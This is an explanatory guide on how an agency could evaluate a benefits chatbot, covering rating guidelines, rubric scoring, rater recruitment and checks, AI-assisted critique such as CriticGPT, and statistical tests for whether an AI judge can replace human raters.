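An answer to the question about cash earnings would pass if it explained which earnings a claimant must declare and declined to help the claimant hide any. The reply "Please phone the agency" would fail at the third step if the chatbot could have answered the question itself.

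DeepMind spared its raters some of these conflicts by asking separately which answer they preferred and whether an answer broke a rule. Raters then don't have to weigh an answer's helpfulness against a broken rule, but the developers still do when they decide how much each kind of judgement should count in training.

### Trying out the guideline

The people who write a guideline know what they mean by it, so they find it hard to notice where it is unclear. Before the main work begins, the agency should have several raters independently use the draft to judge the same 50 or so answers. It can then see which questions they disagreed on and ask those who disagreed why.

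In *When Rubrics Fail*, a University of Oxford study of how developers score medical AI, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in medical answers and asked 12 reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, whether each error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers judged each of 117 errors and agreed on 69% of them.

Agreement varied widely by type of error. The reviewers agreed 84% of the time on nine of the 13 types, such as wrong doses and missed warnings, but only 36% on the other four, which included invented evidence and overconfidence. One planted error was a fictitious study that supported a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist answered no, because the patient already had enough information to decide, but a doctor answered yes, because invented evidence might make the patient more likely to accept the treatment.

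Both reviewers knew that the study was fictitious. They disagreed because the question was unclear about whether making a patient more confident counts as changing their care. More medical training would not have helped, but the researchers might have avoided the disagreement by, for instance, asking separately whether an error made the advice wrong and whether it gave the reader unjustified confidence.

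After rewriting the questions that caused trouble, the agency should test the new version on fresh answers. If it reused the old answers, the raters might agree only because they remembered the discussion.

### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A guideline applies to every answer, but the facts that make an answer good vary from prompt to prompt. A rubric records those facts for one prompt. Each criterion carries points, which are positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. The rater, or an AI judge, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is

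score = points earned ÷ maximum positive points

Negative criteria reduce the points earned but don't change the maximum. Suppose a citizen asks the benefits chatbot how to claim. The chatbot explains the eligibility rule and where to apply, but it omits the deadline and tells the citizen to send a document the agency doesn't need.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the eligibility rule correctly | +5 | Yes | 5 |
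| States the deadline | +4 | No | 0 |
| Says where to apply | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Invents a document requirement | −4 | Yes | −4 |
| Total | | | 3 |

The maximum is 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 points, so the answer scores 3 ÷ 11, or 27%. An answer that only invented the requirement would get −4 points. Developers often raise negative scores to zero.

Different mistakes can produce the same total. The chatbot scores 7 out of 11 if it leaves out the deadline but invents nothing, and also if it includes the deadline but invents the requirement. The developers have to fix a different problem in each case, so they should keep the verdict on each criterion as well as the total. If the agency would never accept an invented requirement, it should make this an automatic failure, since points from other criteria can offset the 4-point penalty.

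The rubric also doesn't penalise wrong deadlines. An answer that wrongly gives the deadline as 31 May earns no points for it, the same as an answer that gives no deadline. The wrong date is worse, because a citizen who sees it is less likely to look up the correct one. The agency could add "States a wrong deadline" at −4.

Including negative criteria in a rubric can change the overall result. In *MedRealMM*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 5,620 cases from real consultations at a Chinese internet hospital and compared AI models with the physicians who had answered the patients. Some of the best models met at least as many positive criteria as the physicians, but they also triggered more of the negative ones, such as unsafe or unsupported advice, and scored lower overall.

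Easy criteria can distort the score too. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Eleven AI models met 60% of the general criteria, such as communicating well or including a disclaimer, but only 39% of those about the case's medical content. A rubric with many general criteria therefore gives too high a score to an answer with little substance.

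To reduce this effect, Zheng and colleagues gave no credit to answers that met fewer than ten criteria. An answer that meets ten scores about 5%, and each further criterion adds the same amount, up to 100% for all 30. The best model met 52% of the criteria on average but scored 33% on this measure.

They chose ten because that was what physicians achieved. One group of physicians wrote answers to 285 cases, and another group scored them against the rubrics. The answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria on average, so a typical score for a qualified physician was 34%, even though that sounds like a clear failure. The benefits agency should have its own experienced staff answer some of the prompts and score their answers too, or it won't know whether 60% is good or bad.

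### Who writes the criteria

Experts in the subject usually write the criteria, because they know which facts matter. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test AI models on conversations about health. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang et al., 2026) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and that 262 physicians took part. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, AI models wrote most of the conversations, but physicians wrote the criteria for each one. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of the patient's situation, and whether the answer follows instructions.

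Expert rubrics take a lot of work. For *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of professional tasks that involve images, an expert spent three to eight hours on each of 200 tasks. The expert gathered the files, did the task, and wrote an average of 71 criteria, nearly all with a justification that showed where the correct answer came from. A second expert in the same occupation then reviewed the task.

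An AI model can save time by writing the first draft of a rubric. For *MedRealMM*, a model drafted each rubric from the consultation and the physician's original answer. Other physicians pointed out missing criteria and wrong weights, and a model revised the draft until they had no more comments. The physicians also removed criteria that fitted the original answer so closely that they would have penalised other good answers. Gong and colleagues had one model propose criteria based on medical guidelines and another reject the weak ones before clinicians reviewed the rest. This produced more than 60,000 criteria for 5,200 simulated patients.

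Experts who edit a draft may correct what is on the page without noticing what is missing. The benefits agency could guard against this by having a caseworker list the essential facts before seeing the model's draft.

There is no standard length or set of weights:

| Test | Criteria per case | Points per criterion |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | About 11 on average | −10 to +10 |
| ClinConsensus | 30 | 1 each, no penalties |
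| MedRealMM | Depends on the case | −20 to +20 |
| MKA | 71 on average | 1 to 5, no penalties |

Zheng and colleagues chose a rubric length of 30 items after a trial in which shorter rubrics missed essential content and longer ones included minor details. They acknowledge that weighting every item equally does not account for how serious an error is, and they leave unequal weights, and penalties for unsafe advice, to later work.

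### Do people and AI judges apply the criteria in the same way?

HealthBench has too many criteria for physicians to mark every new model's answers by hand, so an AI judge, GPT-4.1, marks them. OpenAI checked this judge on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important, such as sending a patient to emergency care when necessary. The conversations fall into seven themes, and on five of them GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. This is a good result, but the judge only had to beat the physicians' level of agreement with one another.

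Zheng and colleagues measured that kind of agreement by having two groups of physicians separately mark 11 models' answers to 250 cases, which gave 82,500 matched criteria. The researchers used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts and equals 1 when the groups agree completely. It averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model had written the answers.

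The physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly sensible but left something important implicit, such as when the patient should seek emergency care. The benefits agency would have the same problem if its chatbot said "apply early, because the scheme closes in spring". One rater might accept this as giving the deadline and another might not. A criterion should therefore make clear whether the answer must state a fact outright. For example, "States the date 31 March" is better than "Covers the deadline".

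The AI judge in this study, GPT-5.1, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with an average score of 0.76. But it was much stricter, marking 37% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%. If an agency replaced its raters with a judge like this, its chatbot's scores could fall by around 15 points without any change in the chatbot. A much smaller model trained on physicians' verdicts did better than GPT-5.1, scoring 0.83.

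### Why experts agreed 71% of the time in one study and 99.8% in another

Two studies of professional work seem to make a strong case for explicit criteria. In the first, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts from 44 occupations compared finished work, such as reports and slide decks, without knowing whether a person or an AI model had made it. They ranked each piece as a whole and explained their choices. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

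In the second paper, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, Singh and colleagues gave three experts one piece of AI work for each of 50 tasks. The experts marked each criterion as passed or failed, and any two of them gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. An AI judge's verdicts matched theirs 96.2% of the time.

Agreement was 71% in *GDPval* and 99.8% in *MKA*, but the gap can't be attributed to rubrics alone because the tasks and what the experts judged also differed. An expert in *GDPval* weighed accuracy, style, layout and relevance, then made one choice, which can go either way when two pieces of work are about equally good. An expert in *MKA* might only have to check whether a spreadsheet cell contained the right number, which is no harder when the rest of the work is mediocre.

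Small disagreements about criteria also add up. If two experts disagree on 0.2% of criteria, and the disagreements fall at random, they will disagree on at least one criterion in about 13% of tasks with 71 criteria. The AI judge got one criterion in 26 wrong, so it would make nearly three mistakes on a task of that size.

Singh and colleagues also had the experts mark only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, to concentrate on facts, figures and structure, and dropped some redundant checks that good work had passed. The weight limit may have raised agreement by excluding vaguer criteria, though dropping the easy checks may have lowered it. The 99.8% agreement therefore applies only to the selected criteria, and agreement on the rest could be higher or lower.

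Judging by these figures, experts agree very closely when a criterion contains the correct answer. Singh and colleagues explain their result this way, since their criteria specified exact values, permitted margins of error and required fields. The physicians who marked *ClinConsensus* also had explicit criteria with two possible verdicts, but they had to interpret free-form medical advice, and they agreed much less. A list of criteria is evidently not enough if raters must still interpret each one. To find out how much its own rubric helps, the benefits agency could have the same raters judge the same answers with and without it.

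High agreement also doesn't show that the rubric contains the right criteria. Other people decided what to check and how much each item should count before the three experts in *MKA* began, so the experts had no opportunity to disagree about those decisions.

### Errors that nobody foresaw

An answer loses points only for mistakes that the rubric's criteria cover. Suppose the chatbot correctly gives the eligibility rule, the deadline and the place to apply, but adds that anyone who is refused must wait a year before applying again. If this is false, a family could lose a year of support because of it. The answer still scores 11 out of 11, because nobody wrote a criterion about reapplying.

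Farrow and colleagues tested how often this happens in medicine. They had OpenAI's o3 model answer questions from three tests that use rubrics: HealthBench; HealthBench Professional, which consists of questions from clinicians; and LiveMedBench, which uses real cases from the internet. Another AI model, which had no access to the rubric, then added one error to each answer, working from a list of 13 types of medical error, and left the rest almost unchanged. A program checked that the edit was small, and an AI judge checked that the error could plausibly affect the patient's care.

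The researchers then scored both versions with the test's own rubric and usual AI judge. If the rubric had covered the error, the original should have scored higher. Usually, the two versions got the same score:

| Test | Pairs of answers | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
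| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

HealthBench Professional did worst, perhaps because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with about 11 in HealthBench.

In the clinical review described earlier, reviewers concluded in 80% of their verdicts that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They were unanimous about wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target. Yet on HealthBench, the original answer outscored the version with a wrong dose in only 20% of pairs, and the version with a wrong threshold in only 16%. When the altered version told a patient who needed urgent care to wait, the original scored higher in 73% of pairs. Physicians writing a rubric can easily foresee that mistake, but they can't list every number that an answer might get wrong.

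The AI judge, rather than the rubric, may have caused some of the missed errors, so the researchers had two other AI models mark a set of HealthBench pairs. A tie was still the most common result. They did not have people mark the pairs with the rubrics. A human rater might well notice a dose a hundred times too high, but could not report it on a form that contains only the listed criteria.

The study's percentages also don't show how many real errors go unnoticed, because errors that a model adds on purpose may differ from those that chatbots make by themselves. The researchers didn't check the original answers for mistakes, but this matters less because any mistakes would usually appear in both versions.

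More detailed criteria help if they contain the relevant facts. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues used three kinds of rubric to score a correct and a false answer to each of 490 medical questions. The figures below show how often the correct answer scored higher, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give 50%.

| Rubric | Small AI judge (Qwen3-14B) | Stronger AI judge (GPT-4.1) |
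|---|---|---|
| The same 12 general criteria for every question | 58% | 79% |
| Criteria for each question, but phrased as general principles | 63% | 67% |
| Criteria for each question that name specific facts | 79% | 83% |

Results depended heavily on the judge's own knowledge when the criteria were general, such as "the response must be medically accurate". When the criteria included specific facts, the weaker judge did almost as well as the stronger one. GPT-4.1 did worse with general criteria written separately for each question than with the fixed list of 12. Removing the fact-checking criteria from the most detailed rubrics lowered GPT-4.1's result on the hardest questions from 79% to 66% and raised ties from 4% to 39%.

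Even these results are probably too favourable, because the model that wrote the detailed rubrics had access to the research summary behind each correct answer. Rubric authors wouldn't normally have such a summary for every claim a chatbot might make.

### Catching what the criteria miss

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they added a criterion for each of their 13 types of error, such as inventing evidence. With these criteria, the AI judge caught 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the wrong treatments. But the researchers knew which errors they had planted, while a developer wouldn't know which errors to look for. The judge also raised false alarms, often marking real studies as invented, especially those published after its training ended.

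For the second remedy, an AI system split each answer into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, and flagged any it could not support. The researchers tried this on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score. The system picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 89% of pairs and flagged it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody checked whether the flagged claims were wrong, so it is unclear how much time a reviewer would waste on false alarms.

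The benefits agency would have an easier task, since it could check claims against its own rules instead of searching the web. This check would catch the false statement about waiting a year, because nothing in the rules supports it. But it can't find a missing deadline, because there is no claim to look up. The agency therefore needs the rubric to check what an answer must include, and the fact-check for everything else the answer asserts.

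Farrow and colleagues also advise keeping clinicians involved wherever mistakes could do serious harm. For the agency, this would mean having caseworkers read a sample of high-scoring answers without the rubric and write down anything that would mislead a citizen. Each error they find can become a new criterion. The agency then has to rescore the old chatbot's answers with the longer rubric before comparing them with the new chatbot's. Otherwise, the new chatbot could look worse only because its rubric had more penalties.

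## Recruiting, training and assisting the raters

The benefits agency now needs people to apply its guideline and rubrics. It could hire crowdworkers, train a team of contractors, use its own caseworkers or ask citizens who have just used the chatbot, and these groups notice different faults.

| Raters | What they judge well | Typical errors | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Clarity, tone, and facts they can quickly look up | Guessing, rushing, and high scores for answers that sound right | Cheap, and hundreds can work at once |
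| Trained contractors | Whether an answer follows a detailed guideline | Missing mistakes outside their own knowledge | Dearer, and they need training first |
| Domain experts | Whether the facts are right and what is missing | Overlooking jargon that confuses everyone else | Expensive and hard to find |
| Ordinary users | Whether they could act on the answer | Rewarding pleasant answers that are wrong | Almost free, but only some users respond |

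In the Hindustan Times, Tallam gave two examples from India. A citizen would notice if a reply in Telugu contained official jargon that no farmer understands. An official would notice if a reply in flawless Hindi cited a procedure that the government had replaced three months earlier.

Raters' pay varies widely. A company that supplies raters to Google paid generalists from $16 an hour and more qualified "super raters" from $21, according to *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* (2025), an investigation by Varsha Bansal for the Guardian. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, offered dermatologists up to $250 an hour, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

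Several cheap raters voting together can make up some of the difference. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, crowdworkers checked whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were accurate. They checked about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote of five or six people was right 80.6% of the time.

### Experts and non-experts on the same answers

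*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how experts and crowdworkers scored the same supportive conversations on 21 aspects of empathy. Agreement between the two groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 aspects. Hiring more crowdworkers would not have closed this gap, because their scores tended to differ from the experts' in the same direction.

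The paper suggests that crowdworkers gave speakers credit for meaning well, while experts judged what the speakers said. The experts' standard came from theories of empathy, but someone in distress might reasonably care more about good intentions. The case for using experts is stronger when the judgement depends on facts.

The depth of a rater's expertise also affects some judgements more than others. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared how near-experts and deep experts assessed research reports written by AI. Their level of expertise made little difference to whether they thought a report contained the required points or its citations supported its claims, but it made a large difference to their judgements of relevance. When shown an AI judge's reasons for disagreeing with them, both groups kept their own verdict about 15–17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the AI's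 verdict significantly more often than deep experts, who tended to call the disagreement subjective.

The agency could therefore ask trained contractors to check whether an answer states the deadline, and save its caseworkers for judging whether the answer addresses the citizen's situation. It should also use caseworkers when it tests an AI judge. The AI judge in this study agreed more closely with near-experts than with experts, so testing a judge only against near-experts could make it look better than it is.

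### Screening and training

A screening test should resemble the job. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, applicants to rating companies have a video interview with an AI avatar that analyses their answers and speech, including how fast they talk and how often they say "um". Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, but fluent speech is poor evidence that someone will notice a missing deadline. The agency would learn more by asking applicants to judge 20 of its chatbot's answers.

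The agency needs reference verdicts to mark this test. Several caseworkers can judge each answer independently, discuss any differences, and record the correct verdict and the reason for it. New raters then practise on other answers and see the reference verdict and reason after each one. Once real work starts, the agency mixes in answers with known verdicts, repeats some answers after a week or two, and has a second person audit a sample.

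| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screening test | People who can't do the task | People who try hard once and then stop |
| Practice items | Misreadings of the guideline | Situations that don't come up in practice |
| Feedback against reference answers | Mistakes that a rater keeps making | Errors in the reference answers, which raters then learn |
| Hidden check items | Guessing and inattention | Mistakes on harder items, and raters who recognise the checks |
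| Repeated items | Raters who change their minds | Consistent mistakes, such as passing every answer |
| Audits | Weak reasoning and copied comments | Mistakes that the auditor would also make |

Raters need to be given many hidden checks, because a rater who flips a coin on pass-or-fail questions has a 25% chance of getting both right if there are only two. With 20 checks and a pass mark of 15, that rater's chance of passing falls to 2%, while a rater who is right 90% of the time still has a 99% chance. The agency can spread the 20 checks over several days.

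The checks also shouldn't all be easy. Researchers often choose items on which nearly everyone agreed in a trial. These items have clear right answers, but they mainly test whether raters are paying attention. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a study of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, used attention checks and asked its 468 crowdworkers to explain the problems they found. Even so, each rater's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the other raters' scores (0.32).

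If many raters fail the same check, the agency should suspect a problem with the reference answer or the guideline. If one rater fails many checks, the agency should retrain or remove that person and have someone else redo the affected work, because otherwise the bad ratings stay in the data.

### Secret AI use and sabotage

These checks rely on raters making their own judgements, which the OpenAI contractors who lost their jobs for using AI did not do. One contractor told Cox, who reported the removals in 404 Media on 22 September 2026, that people used AI "all the time". Another, whose termination letter cited the "authenticity" of their work, said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. If a rater pastes in an AI's opinion, the developer pays for human judgement but gets something it could have produced itself.

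People who audit this work on OpenAI's projects may not use AI detectors, which an internal document describes as unreliable. Suppose 5% of comments are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the human-written ones. Out of 1,000 comments, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 48, so more than half of the accusations would be false.

Auditors instead look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. The document tells them to judge the overall pattern and not to tell raters what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. But a careful writer who likes dashes or an experienced rater who works fast could show the same signs without using AI. Before removing anyone, the agency could ask them to explain a few recent verdicts in a live conversation. Mercor also makes its contractors install time-tracking software,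 Mint reported, but such software may not detect a chatbot used on a phone.

Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference among hundreds of raters, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

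A saboteur does less damage when more people judge each item. If three honest raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 90% of the time. If a saboteur who always chooses wrongly replaces one of them, this falls to 64%. With five raters, the same replacement lowers the figure from 94% to 82%. If only one person judges each item, the saboteur's choices go straight into the data. Hidden checks should quickly expose someone who always picks the worst answer, but someone who does so only occasionally could pass as an ordinary careless rater.

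### Time pressure and working conditions

Honest raters also make mistakes when they have too little time. Ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, the company that supplies Google's raters, described their work to the Guardian. One said her time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating answers of around 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. Another got less than a week's training. Managers first told her to put quality before quantity, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

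Raters also had to judge answers on subjects they didn't understand. Google had let them skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, but in December 2024 it told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One rater had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, which he said he knew nothing about. A rater's note is useful only if someone then passes the item to an expert, because otherwise the data contains a score from a person who couldn't judge the answer.

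When two raters disagreed, they met to agree on a verdict. One worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". A verdict reached this way records one person's opinion as agreement. The agency should have raters record their verdicts before they discuss them, and it should keep those original verdicts.

Google told the Guardian that the ratings are one of many measures of its systems and do not directly affect its models. The workers' accounts don't measure how many extra mistakes the shorter limits caused. But similar complaints come from elsewhere. A contractor interviewed by Bianet said her client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers time pressure,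 inadequate training and unclear measures of performance.

The agency could measure the effect itself by giving some raters twice as long and comparing their results on the hidden checks with those of the other raters. It should also pay for training time, let raters skip items they can't judge, and warn them before they see disturbing material. One of Google's raters said nobody had warned her that the job involved violent and sexual content.

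### CriticGPT

Developers also give raters AI help openly. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes the parts it identifies as wrong and explains why. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it mainly on code. Their contractors had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and spent about 50 minutes reviewing each answer. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than the AI critics, partly because they didn't know the relevant software libraries.

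OpenAI trained CriticGPT in four steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one.
2. They checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, to keep the bugs difficult.
3. They compared several critiques of the altered code.
4. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons, and then used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write critiques that scored highly.

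Planting bugs made the comparisons easier, because the contractors knew what a good critique had to find. With ordinary answers, they might not have noticed what a critique missed.

A critic that lists more problems catches more bugs but raises more false alarms. Some of the bugs it reports don't exist, and others are trivial. OpenAI controlled this by generating 28 partial and complete critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest total of

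reward model score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. Suppose 20 of the agency's 200 answers contain a wrong rule. A cautious critic might flag 15 answers, 12 of them correctly, while a bolder one flags 60, 18 of them correctly. The bolder critic finds six more errors but gives raters 42 false alarms instead of three. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have been too expensive.

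Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted its comments or kept them unchanged, and added their own less often.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of these cases, agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount. The gap between these figures overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. OpenAI didn't test whether a model trained on the assisted ratings was better.

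### When raters follow the AI

People who get help from an AI may adopt its opinion as their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this with 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (ACL 2025). In the main experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 themes each excerpt contained. Some worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by an AI model.

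The suggestions did not save time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt on average without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though part of the increase may have come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident. Their labels also moved sharply towards the AI's:

| Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
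| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score when tested against the people's labels (F1, maximum 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent this. The hidden checks didn't detect it either, since people were still paying attention even though they were no longer judging independently. Each person had two checks among about 20 excerpts, and the failure rate, 11.6% overall, did not change significantly when people had suggestions.

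GPT-4's higher score in the last row is particularly misleading because the labels used to test it had become more like its own, while the model itself had not improved. This shift could also have changed the study's conclusions about vaccination. People working alone found only four excerpts in which someone based a decision on data, while those who saw text suggestions found 19. Some suggestions may have improved the labels, since there was no definitive answer key, but labels that depend on a model can't be used to test it independently.

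In tasks with known answers, AI help can also make people worse at correcting the AI. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. One kind of assistant offered up to three possible answers with reasons. Another split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

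Overall accuracy, based on the most common answer of three people, changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with one assistant and 64.5% with the other. But on questions that the AI model got wrong by itself, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first assistant and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. Accuracy rose on questions the AI got right by itself, where no correction was needed. Shi and colleagues caution that they only compared results under different conditions, so they can't be sure the assistance caused the change.

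In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of AI assistance. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and quotations improved their accuracy where the AI was right and did not reduce it where the AI was wrong. As raters gained practice, however, this evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate.

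The agency could therefore show its raters the relevant rule without the AI's verdict. If it wants them to see a critique, it should have them record their own verdict first, and keep both the original and any revised verdict. The people who judge answers used to test an AI should see none of that AI's suggestions.

### Dividing the work between people and an AI judge

If the agency wants an AI judge to handle most answers on its own, it should first have people label a sample and compare their labels with the AI's, because the quality of AI judges varies with the task. In *HumanAgencyBench*, OpenAI's o3 model agreed more closely with the average human score (0.58) than individual crowdworkers did with the average score of the other crowdworkers (0.32).

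Specialists are harder for AI judges to match. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave AI judges the same pairs of medical answers that clinical specialists had compared. The AI judges generally agreed with the specialists about which model was best, but ranked the other models differently and exaggerated the gaps between models. Two of the better-aligned judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, had average correlations with the specialists of only 0.47 and 0.27. An agency could use such a judge to look for the best of several chatbots, but couldn't rely on it to measure how much better that one is.

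The next step is to decide which answers people should see. Jain and colleagues had their AI fact-checker judge each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict. They measured the fact-checker's confidence as the share of usable attempts that gave this verdict. If the confidence was 62% or less, people judged the sentence instead.

| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
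| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People judged only 280 sentences, or 15% of the total. On these, their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, while the AI was right 60.5% of the time. The real gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the 62% limit after seeing which limits worked best on the same sentences.

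Shi and colleagues had less success. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of their items, so a perfect way of choosing between them would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The methods they tried were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two alone. Their study covered eight very different sets of questions, and the AI's confidence was only a moderate guide to when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues had a single task and a more dependable measure of confidence. The agency's work is closer to Jain and colleagues' task, but the agency would still have to test whether its judge is less confident when it is wrong.

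The agency should have people check the answers about which the AI is unsure, and every answer where a mistake could make someone lose their benefit or help someone commit fraud. People should also check a random sample of the answers about which the AI is confident, because otherwise nobody would discover the mistakes it makes confidently.

When the agency changes the AI judge, it has to repeat the comparison, because two judges can apply the same rubric with different strictness. It can reuse the old labelled sample for this. When the chatbot changes, the agency needs a new labelled sample, because the new answers may contain mistakes that the judge has not been tested on.

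### The Alternative Annotator Test

Comparing an AI judge with people leaves open how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, also presented at ACL, proposed a test that compares the AI with each person in turn. It works like this:

1. At least three people independently judge the same 50 to 100 answers, and so does the AI.
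2. Leave out one person, A. For each answer, work out what share of the other people agree with the AI and what share agree with A.
3. Count how often the AI's share is at least as high as A's, and how often A's is at least as high as the AI's. Ties count for both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the AI falls short of A by less than a chosen allowance, ε. If it does, the AI "wins" against A.
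5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three caseworkers judge 100 answers. The AI matches the other two better than A does on 6 answers, A does better on 10, and they tie on 84. The AI is then at least as good on 90% and A on 94%, a difference (d) of 0.04. The differences on individual answers have a standard deviation (s) of 0.40. With an allowance of 0.2, the result is

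t = (d − ε) / (s / √n) = (0.04 − 0.20) / (0.40 / √100) = −4.0

This gives a p-value of 0.00006, so the AI wins even though it did slightly worse than A. With an allowance of 0.1, t would be −1.5 and the p-value would be 0.07, which is too high for the AI to win.

Suppose that the p-values for the other two caseworkers are 0.012 and 0.09. The correction, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, compares the three values, from smallest to largest, with limits of 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. Only the first two are below their limits, so the AI wins against two of the three caseworkers and passes.

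The allowance reflects how much money and effort the AI saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the AI would replace experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. This makes the test most lenient where raters are most expensive, which may also be where mistakes matter most. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if researchers justify them, and the agency would have good reason to choose a smaller one.

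The basic test can also be badly misleading when most answers deserve the same verdict. Suppose all three caseworkers pass the same 90 answers and fail the same 10. An AI that passes every answer ties with each caseworker on 90 and loses on 10, so d is 0.10. With an allowance of 0.2, the AI beats all three caseworkers even though it finds none of the bad answers. Calderon and colleagues offer a version that gives rare verdicts more weight, and the agency should use it if most of its answers pass.

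Weak raters also make the test easier to pass, so anyone reporting a pass should say who the raters were and how well they agreed. They should also report the results for each quality separately. When Calderon and colleagues tested AI judges on images of skin lesions, all the judges passed on colour but struggled with shape.

The original test needs the same people to judge every item, which is often impractical with crowdworkers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human verdicts on each, replaces one verdict with the AI's, and measures how agreement changes. By default, the AI passes if the test shows with 95% confidence that this substitution increases disagreement by less than 10%. The measure corrects for agreement by chance, so the AI that passes every item would fail this test. In the example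 above, it would lower agreement from 1 to 0.47.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 AI models on 20 datasets. The models passed the test in 35% of the combinations, or 47% when the researchers used the best way of prompting each one. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One set of images had known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine AI judges that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate judges did.

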